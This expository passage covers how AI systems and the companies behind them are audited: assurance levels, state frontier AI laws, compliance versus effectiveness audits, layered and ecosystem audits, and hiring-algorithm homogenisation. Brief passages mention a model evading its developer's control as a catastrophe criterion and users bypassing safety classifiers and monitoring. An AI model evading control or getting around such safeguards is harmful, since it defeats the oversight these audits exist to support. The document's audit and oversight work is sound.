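To check the list, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The four categories covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. The test is fairly weak because the categories are so broad and the researchers themselves judged which harms were significant. They deliberately leave slow structural changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, out of the list because these are hard to link to one company's actions.

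### Why audit the whole company

An auditor can be right about one model, for example in finding that a developer's public chatbot reliably refuses to help with hacking, and still mislead people about the developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

- The company's researchers may be using a more capable model without the same safeguards, which the auditor never saw.
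- The company may give the chatbot a new tool or relax one of its filters a week after the audit.
- Someone may build the model into an agent that splits a harmful task into steps, each of which looks harmless.
- A thief may steal the model's weights and run it without any safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine three aspects of a company: its models and the systems around them, its computing hardware, and its governance. Hardware records can reveal undisclosed activity. If a company used its chips for far more computation than its declared projects required, it might have trained a model that the auditors did not know about. Governance covers who can stop a release, how staff report problems, and whether written procedures match what employees describe in interviews.

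This is a strong argument against judging a company by its best-known product. Brundage and colleagues still accept that individual audits may focus on one part of a company. In that case, the auditors should state what they assumed about the rest. Auditing whole companies remains largely untested, since most outside assessments up to the end of 2025 looked at technical systems, often only the models, and paid little attention to how companies make decisions.

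### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tells readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What could still go unnoticed | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests several versions of one system and sees some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take great skill to bring out; secret models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
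| AAL-2, moderate | Months; sees logs and safety records, and interviews staff from several departments | The auditor got the same results as the company's own tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to investigate anything | The company carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
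| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; unannounced inspections and hardware that records any tampering | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, while at AAL-4, the highest level, they assume it is well funded and determined to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues model AAL-4 partly on how arms control treaties are verified, and think it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

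In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and they considered this review one of the first AAL-1 audits.

The cost estimates are very uncertain, but the lower levels seem affordable. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold above which the state laws impose their main duties. The levels describe the effort and access an audit involves, and nobody has yet measured how many more faults an AAL-2 audit finds than an AAL-1 audit. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI systems, so they could benefit if companies adopted it.

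### What three American states require

California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) was the model for the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they manage catastrophic risks.

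| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start in January 2028 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer approaches ten subjects, such as risk thresholds and security | Describes "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten | As in California |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
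| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Advocates also wanted audits in the earlier laws, but those provisions were dropped before the laws passed, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 describes an audit duty that would have begun in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. California and New York still ask developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but this is much weaker than a duty to hire an auditor.

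In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework section of the law, explains any important departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

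The law does not set a level of assurance. It requires the developer to give auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the developer can make auditors read them on its premises and forbid note-taking. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted report, so they may not see everything the auditor found. A negative result carries no automatic penalty, though the attorney general can sue a developer that has broken its own framework.

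### What counts as a catastrophe

The three laws define catastrophic risk in the same way. There must be a "foreseeable and material" risk that the developer's activities will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm has to come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

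- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude some very serious harms, as a few imaginary cases show.

| Foreseeable event | Does it count? | Reason |
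|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a biological weapon that kills 60 people in one attack | Yes | It meets all the conditions |
| A model acting on its own destroys $2 billion of equipment in a cyberattack | Yes | It meets all the conditions |
| A criminal closely directs a model through the same cyberattack | Probably not | A human oversees the model's conduct |
| A chatbot contributes to 80 suicides over a year | No | There is no single incident, and the model does none of the listed things |
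| A developer's shares lose $5 billion in value after a model escapes its control | No | The laws do not count lost share value as damage to property |
| Hiring software wrongly rejects 100,000 carers | No | Nobody dies or suffers serious injury, and no property is damaged |

The laws also exclude risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form, and from lawful activities of the federal government.

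The figures set a minimum severity for a catastrophe but not a minimum probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths. Developers might disagree about whether that chance is material, and an auditor would have no numerical threshold for deciding.

The threshold of 50 people looks like a political compromise. The earlier California draft set it at 100, and the findings at the start of the final act do not explain the change. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but it is not required to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

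A threshold keeps the laws focused on dangers that few other rules address, and it gives companies some certainty. California's legislators also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. The duty to report incidents also covers some harms below the threshold, because a single death or injury is enough if a developer loses control of a model or someone steals its weights. But even a thorough audit under the Illinois law could find nothing wrong at a company whose chatbot regularly harms vulnerable users.

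The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a wider scope. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Act defines systemic risks as those that come from the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Under the DSA, a systemic risk comes from the design or use of a platform, so a company that runs both a platform and a powerful model may have to carry out two different assessments. The code does not require a general yearly audit like the one in the DSA.

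### Keeping a promise and preventing harm

The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company does what its framework says. Suppose a developer's framework promises safeguards for any model that can complete at least half of a set of hacking exercises. If its new model completes 45% of them, the company can release it without the safeguards and still be following its framework.

A compliance auditor would check that the company ran the exercises before release, recorded the result correctly and had the right people review it. If so, the company passes. An effectiveness auditor would ask why the company chose half, whether skilled testers could have got the model to complete more exercises, and whether the exercises resemble real attacks. This auditor might conclude the model was dangerous even though the company had kept its promise.

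It is much easier to audit whether a developer follows its policy than whether the policy prevents catastrophes. In a compliance audit, both sides know the criterion beforehand, and the evidence is mostly records and tests that the auditor can repeat. Such an audit can also catch serious faults, such as managers under commercial pressure skipping a test or releasing a model before the results arrive. The absence of catastrophes so far proves little about whether a policy prevents them, so the auditor has to rely on proxies such as hacking exercises, which have validity problems of their own.

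But a company that can fail an audit only by breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less. A developer with a strict, precise framework may fail an audit that a developer with a vague one passes. The Illinois law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Google's privacy assessments had the same weakness as the DSA's benchmarks, because the company supplied the standard it was judged by.

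The law provides some protection against empty promises by requiring the framework to address how the company sets its risk thresholds and reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, and by prohibiting the company from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These provisions do not require the auditor to judge whether the thresholds are sensible. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies, and to choose measures and criteria themselves where necessary.

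Illinois could get some of the benefit without setting technical limits itself. It could require auditors to state, separately from their verdict on compliance, whether they think the company's main tests could detect the danger each is meant to detect. Auditors would sometimes disagree, but customers and legislators could at least tell whether a company is keeping a demanding promise or an easy one.

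### The case for breadth and the risk of paperwork

Broad duties are useful when nobody knows which harm will come next. If the DSA had listed only the dangers legislators understood in 2022, platforms could have ignored dangers created by new features. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that a fixed list of tests for frontier models would soon be out of date because the models' behaviour and uses change so quickly. A broad duty also makes it harder for a company to steer auditors towards its safest product.

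The objection to asking auditors a very broad question is that they will look for the evidence that is easiest to collect. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditors can come to focus on what is easiest to assess instead of what is most dangerous, and that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They cite financial auditing, where firms that depended on a few large clients missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard. Companies also tend to have more documents about their procedures than about the people those procedures are supposed to protect.

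A second criticism concerns who makes the decisions. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* argues that applying the concepts in Article 34 requires value judgements about how platforms should work. For instance, a platform has to decide how much public debate it will restrict to protect teenagers from distressing content. If the platform makes this decision and its auditor checks only the paperwork, the people affected have no say. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) therefore urges the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators that reports on the main risks each year, to examine platforms' assessments critically and use research by academics and civil society groups.

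The evidence does not show that broad duties inevitably produce mere paperwork. New York City's hiring law was very narrow, and many employers still published nothing. The studies of DSA audits cover few reports and do not compare the DSA with a narrower law. The more specific problem is that companies supply the criteria for judging themselves. A regulator can set the criteria itself without narrowing the duty. The Commission's guidelines on minors did so for account settings, whereas the Illinois law leaves each developer to write its own thresholds.

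## Connecting a systems-level view to specific tests

An auditor can keep a wide view of a system and still test narrow claims about it. The auditor can trace one harm through its causes, divide the audit into layers, ask a whole institution a fixed set of questions, or measure a harm that several systems cause together.

### Following a harm along its causal path

Many large companies have an internal audit department, which checks the company's own controls and reports to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, adapt the methods of such departments to frontier developers. The auditor gets from a broad risk to specific tests in five steps:

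1. List the company's main risks and rate each one by likelihood and impact.
2. Map the risk pathways, which are the different routes by which a risk could turn into harm.
3. Break each pathway into a chain of steps and mark the control points, where a safeguard could stop the harm.
4. Treat each control point as an auditable unit, meaning a process or system that an auditor can examine separately. The inventory of all such units in the company is the audit universe.
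5. Choose units for the coming year's audit plan, starting where the most risk remains despite existing safeguards, and ask the board to approve it.

Their worked example is an outsider who uses a model's hacking skills to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack. It yields five auditable units.

| Auditable unit | What a good result would show |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model's hacking ability | The company recognises a dangerous ability before release |
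| The safety classifier, software that screens the model's answers | It blocks help with cyberattacks even when users try to get around it |
| Monitoring after release | The company detects patterns of misuse |
| Incident response | The company can contain misuse once it has confirmed it |
| Release decisions | Managers give enough weight to the risk of cyberattacks |

A broad risk can lead to a specific request. In a sample finding, the company's standard retention rules delete conversation logs before investigators can use them. The auditor recommends keeping the logs of flagged conversations for longer, for example 90 days, and the report names the team responsible and a deadline.

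The method can find faults only on pathways somebody has thought of. An auditor who mapped only misuse of the company's own product would overrate the classifier and the monitoring, because neither works on a stolen copy of the model. Gomez and colleagues avoid this by listing theft as a separate risk, but no list is certain to be complete. Some units may also wait a long time for an audit, since the sample plan allots 280 days of work to three of the five units. All the ratings and findings are invented for illustration, so they are not evidence of how well the method would work at a real frontier developer.

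### Dividing the work into layers

Auditors can also divide the work between the companies that build and use a model. In a 2023 paper on large language models, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues proposed governance audits of the company that develops a model, model audits before its release, and application audits of the products built on it. The auditors of each layer pass their results to the others. If the hospital chain's vendor had built its scoring tool on a public language model, the work might divide like this:

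| Layer | What the auditor examines | What the other auditors need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | How the model's developer approves releases and handles complaints | Which uses the developer has ruled out, and how it announces changes |
| Model | How the language model rates résumés that differ only in a career gap | The size of any penalty and the version that showed it |
| Application | The vendor's finished tool, with the chain's cut-off | Whether the penalty costs anyone an interview |

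Auditing each layer takes different skills, and the findings go out of date at different rates. Gomez and colleagues use slightly different layers (the model, the systems around it and governance). They expect findings about models to go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around safeguards, and findings about governance to last longest.

An audit of only one layer can be badly misleading. Before its data breach in 2017, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them. A governance auditor who read only the documents could have given the company a good report. Auditors of the surrounding systems can check whether a company would notice that someone had bypassed its safeguards, but they need the model auditor to tell them how often attempts to bypass them succeed.

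The layers are therefore useful only if somebody connects them, and this seldom happens even in research. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* cites Mökander's observation that there is little exchange between work on auditing companies' processes and work on auditing their technology. Its researchers tried to join the two by interviewing people involved at every stage of a system's life and grading both the process and its results. They applied the method to a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and the early results were encouraging. But they did not test whether a better process causes better outcomes, so a high grade for process is still weak evidence that a product treats people well.

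### Putting explicit questions to a whole institution

Ecosystem audits, which often rely on open-ended interviews, are easier to repeat and compare if the auditor sets the questions in advance. Radiya-Dixit (2022), in *A Sociotechnical Audit*, did this for police use of face recognition in England and Wales.

Radiya-Dixit drafted questions from the British government's guidance on data and AI, adapted them using research and legal sources on police surveillance, and revised them after talking to 35 people from the police, government, universities and campaign groups. The final list has 41 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an ethics committee can veto the project and whether the force forbids officers to use the technology to identify peaceful protesters. Each "yes" scores one point.

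| Trial | Legal standards (of 19) | Technical reliability (of 5) | Human decisions (of 8) | Expertise and oversight (of 9) | Total (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Wales Police, live cameras, 2017–2019 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Metropolitan Police, live cameras, 2016–2019 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| South Wales Police, mobile phones, 2021–2022 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

A test of the software alone would have missed many of these failures. For example, South Wales Police used its live cameras at a peaceful protest against the arms trade, and 63% of the people attending its ethics committee's meetings were members of the force.

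The technical results were also poor, with only 24% of the live system's matches correct in South Wales and 19% in London. Police forces often quote a figure that looks better, the number of false matches as a share of everyone scanned. If a camera scans 10,000 people and produces ten matches, seven of them wrong, that share is 0.07%. Officers reviewed the matches before acting on them, but of those they accepted and could then check, only 69% were correct in South Wales and 36% in London.

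The total scores are harder to interpret than the individual answers. A question is scored "no" if the public cannot find the answer, so a low score can reflect secrecy, bad practice or both. The Metropolitan Police got no credit for an internal evaluation of bias because it did not publish the results. All the questions also count equally, so translating documents into immigrants' languages adds about as much to the score as limiting who can be on a watchlist. Radiya-Dixit refined the questions after trying them on these three trials, so the trials are not an independent test of the questions.

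The audit has a wide scope and precise questions but is less precise about the intended change. Radiya-Dixit addresses policymakers, regulators, campaigners and researchers, and supports a ban on police face recognition in public places. No official is responsible for changing a particular answer from "no" to "yes". A conference paper by Radiya-Dixit and Neff (2023), also titled *A Sociotechnical Audit*, draws lessons for researchers who want to design similar audits.

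It is unclear whether the audit changed what the police did. In *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023), published six months after the audit, the research centre behind the audit welcomed new tests of both forces' systems by the National Physical Laboratory, which showed a substantial improvement in the accuracy of live face recognition. But the police had a strong reason to run such tests even without the audit, because the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police in 2020, partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to check its software for racial or gender bias.

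Anna Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues used a more open format for their 2019 study of child welfare algorithms. They held workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare services, agency staff and service providers. Much of the participants' discomfort with algorithms came from distrust of the existing child welfare system. A better model would do little to reduce that distrust, and a fixed list of questions about the software might never have revealed it. The researchers suggested more transparency and better communication, which are harder to verify than a rule about watchlists. Auditors could hold similar workshops first and base their questions on what participants say.

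### Measuring a harm that several systems cause together

Some harms don't show up in an audit of any single organisation. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply to the same three hospitals, and each hospital wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the hospitals' errors are independent, about 8 people will be rejected by all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%). If the hospitals all use the same tool with the same cut-off and the same information, they will reject the same 200 people (20%).

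| Number of hospitals that reject a person | People, if errors are independent | People, if all three use the same tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 800 |
| One | 384 | 0 |
| Two | 96 | 0 |
| All three | 8 | 200 |
| Wrongful rejections in total | 600 | 600 |

Separate audits of the three hospitals would show an error rate of 20% at each one in both cases. To see the difference, an auditor has to follow the same applicants across all three hospitals and compare the share rejected by every hospital with the share that independent decisions would produce. That expected share is the product of the hospitals' rejection rates.

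Researchers call this pattern outcome homogenisation. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that it increases when organisations' systems share components, even if the systems are not identical. In 2023, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues looked for it in commercial services that classify text, images and speech, and found some cases that every available service got wrong. Improving one service rarely helped with these cases and mostly benefited people whom another service already classified correctly.

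*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured homogenisation in real hiring records from Pymetrics, which assesses job applicants through online games. The records covered about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the decisions had been independent, roughly 3% (0.418⁴) would have been rejected for all four. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation.

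This is partly because Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. It also used 42 of its models for more than one employer, so a person could apply to a different company and receive the same score.

The researchers then calculated how applicants would have fared in jobs they had never applied for, which gave results for 939 people on 495 models. Even the least successful person was recommended by 52 models. Because people do not apply everywhere, the researchers also limited each person to models that shared applicants with those the person had actually faced. Under this limit, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

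The researchers could not tell from these figures how many rejections were mistakes, because they had no separate measure of who was qualified. They compared the Pymetrics records with an earlier experiment in which other researchers sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every company was close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. But the fictional applicants were meant to be equally appealing, and real applicants differ in ability, so some of the repeated rejections in the Pymetrics records might reflect employers' agreement about weak candidates.

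Buying from different vendors may not stop the same applicants from being rejected everywhere. In a simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to select a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3% if each firm had selected applicants at random.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models from different developers before and after post-training, when developers refine a model's behaviour with examples and feedback. The models chose between pairs of fictional candidates. At least nine of the ten models rejected the same candidate in 5.6% of cases before post-training and 17.3% afterwards. After post-training, the rate was higher for candidates aged 45 or over (20.1%) than for those aged 35 or under (14.5%).

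Most of that increase came from closer agreement about skills and experience, which employers would welcome. The experiment probably also overstates how often real applicants would be rejected everywhere, since all ten models compared each candidate with the same rival for the same job. The age gap is more worrying because it appeared between candidates with the same skills and work history. Bone and colleagues conclude that auditing each model separately is not enough, and want regulators to measure how closely different employers' biases match.

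*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes earlier theoretical work in which homogenisation through a shared algorithm left employers worse off but improved the average outcome for applicants. A few applicants can lose every chance of a job even when the average improves, so auditors should report both the average outcome and how many applicants are shut out entirely.

The main practical obstacle is getting the data. Competing employers rarely share records about individual applicants, and a vendor that holds them has little reason to release them. Pymetrics agreed to share its data, but Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the Digital Services Act does for large platforms. Even with the data, it can be hard to say who should make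 a change, because each employer controls only its own decisions.

### Who covers the gaps between narrow audits

Suppose the vendor's auditor tests the scoring model with correct employment dates, and the hospital chain's auditor checks how recruiters use the scores. Both could do their work well and still miss that the software misreads "2019–21" and records a gap that never existed. The error occurs where one component passes information to another, and neither auditor was responsible for checking that step.

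Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working acceptably when conditions change. They say any claim about it must state what the auditor tested, what counted as acceptable and under which conditions. A reader can then see that a test on clean dates doesn't show how the system handles messy ones. They drew 43 requirements for such audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to assess them. The practitioners' comments led to one more, on external components and suppliers. Practitioners probably see more often than academics how a supplier's change can cause a fault. Nobody has yet shown that audits designed around the requirements find more problems.

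Someone also has to compare the audits. Each auditor could list the assumptions behind a result, such as "the software reads dates correctly", and one person could check whether another audit had tested them. Within a company, the internal audit department is well placed to do this because it can see several teams' work. For a product with many suppliers, the best choice is the organisation that uses the product on people, since its contracts can require suppliers to give it access and notify it of changes. Neither can see what happens at competing employers. Only a regulator is likely to have the authority to collect records from all of them, although researchers can sometimes persuade a vendor to share them.

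### Whether local tests can add up

Even without gaps, a process can fail a criterion that each of its steps meets. Suppose the criterion is that qualified carers must succeed at no less than 90% of the rate for other qualified applicants. They pass the hospital chain's cut-off at exactly 90% of the others' rate, and recruiters then invite the carers who passed to interview at 90% of the rate for the others who passed. Each step meets the criterion, but over both steps carers get interviews at only 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of the others' rate, so the process as a whole fails.

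The combined effect of safeguards is also hard to estimate from separate tests. Suppose a classifier stops 98% of 10,000 harmful requests, so 200 get through, and a separate test shows that monitoring catches 90% of misuse. Applying that rate to the 200 requests would leave 20 undetected, but the requests that got past the classifier are probably the best disguised, so monitoring may catch far fewer than 90% of them. The auditor would have to test the monitoring on those 200 requests.

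Testing only the final result has the opposite weakness, because it can miss faults that cancel each other out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group on one characteristic and penalises it on another, so that its overall results look equal even though some members of the group lose out. Ferrara also argues that fairness in networks and rankings depends on how people and places are connected. For example, route-planning software can improve overall traffic flow while taking passing customers away from one neighbourhood's shops, a harm that an auditor would miss by checking each route separately.

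Local tests can support a conclusion about a specific harm if the auditor knows all the important routes to it, tests the links between steps and runs at least one end-to-end test. When the harm depends on how several organisations' decisions overlap, someone has to measure the overlap directly. No collection of tests can establish that a system is harmless, because the systems-level map may omit a harm that nobody has thought of.

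### A complete specification for the résumé tool

The hospital chain could combine these approaches in one specification that starts with a map of how a carer might lose the chance of a job.

| Step | Who controls it | What could go wrong | How the audit covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter writes the job requirements | Head of recruitment | An unnecessary demand for recent work excludes carers | Interviews with recruiters before testing begins |
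| Software extracts dates and certificates | Vendor | It invents a gap or misses a certificate | Test 1, with a manual check of 100 résumés |
| The model scores the résumé | Vendor | It deducts points for a gap | Test 1 |
| The cut-off hides low scorers | Head of recruitment | The deduction costs a carer an interview | Test 1 |
| Recruiters choose whom to interview | Head of recruitment | They turn down carers whom the tool passed | Test 2 |
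| Rejected applicants try other hospitals | Each hospital | The other hospitals reject the same people | Test 3 |
| Ward managers interview and hire | Ward managers | They prefer applicants without a gap | Excluded |

All three tests concern nursing-assistant vacancies from January to June. As before, two nurse managers judge who is qualified, with a practical skills test as a check. The auditor again needs at least 385 qualified people with a caring gap and 385 without any gap of a year or more.

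| | Test 1: the score | Test 2: the route to an interview | Test 3: rejection everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The current version of the tool, at the chain's cut-off | The tool and the recruiters together | Résumé screening at the chain and two nearby hospitals |
| Harm | A gap puts qualified people below the cut-off | Qualified people lose interviews at either step | Qualified people lose every chance of a local job |
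| Affected people | Applicants with a caring gap of a year or more | The same | All qualified applicants, with separate results for carers |
| Measure | The share above the cut-off, with a second scoring in which only the dates change | The share whom recruiters invite to interview | The share of the same résumés that all three hospitals reject |
| Criterion | At least nine tenths of the share for applicants without a gap | At least nine tenths of the share for applicants without a gap | No more than 5% in either group |
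| Addressee | Head of recruitment, and the vendor for the repair | Head of recruitment | The chain's board |
| Intended change | Suspend the tool within 30 days and reread rejected applications; the vendor removes the deduction for every kind of gap within 90 days | Within 60 days, a second recruiter reviews each rejection of an applicant with a gap | Within 60 days, a recruiter reads the application of anyone who requests it, whatever the score |

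The second scoring in Test 1 separates the effect of the gap from the effect of a lapsed certificate. Test 2 covers the whole route from application to interview, so it would detect two small losses that add up to a large one. If the tool passes Test 1 but the whole route fails Test 2, the auditor should look at the recruiters' decisions first.

For Test 3, each hospital runs the same résumés through its own screening process and tells the auditor only who passed. The applicants have to consent, and the other two hospitals have no obligation to help. If those hospitals refuse, the auditor can at least ask the vendor which hospitals in the area use its tool. If each hospital wrongly rejected a fifth of qualified applicants, all three would reject 0.8% of them with independent errors and 20% with a single shared tool. The 5% limit lies between these figures and is a judgement that the board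 has to defend. The board cannot change the other hospitals' tools, but having a person read the résumés at the chain would give every applicant one chance that does not depend on the software.

The specification also lists what the audit leaves out.

| Excluded | Reason | Who could take it up |
|---|---|---|
| People who never apply | The chain has no records of them | The head of recruitment, through a survey of local carers |
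| Job interviews and offers | They need different evidence, such as notes and observation | The director of nursing, in a separate audit |
| Other jobs at the hospitals | The nurse managers cannot judge who is qualified for them | The head of recruitment, before using the tool for those jobs |
| Differences by race and sex | They need demographic data and, in some places, a measure set by law, such as New York City's impact ratios | The chain's lawyers, in a parallel audit |
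| People with a gap due to illness | There may be too few for a reliable comparison of success rates | The same auditor, by changing the dates and reasons on their résumés |
| The developer of any underlying language model | The chain has no right to inspect it | The vendor or a regulator |
| Staffing budgets | The head of recruitment cannot change them | The board |

The auditor gives the board this list with the test results, and the board decides which exclusion to audit next. The head of recruitment keeps the map and adds to it whenever a complaint or a change of supplier reveals a missing step.
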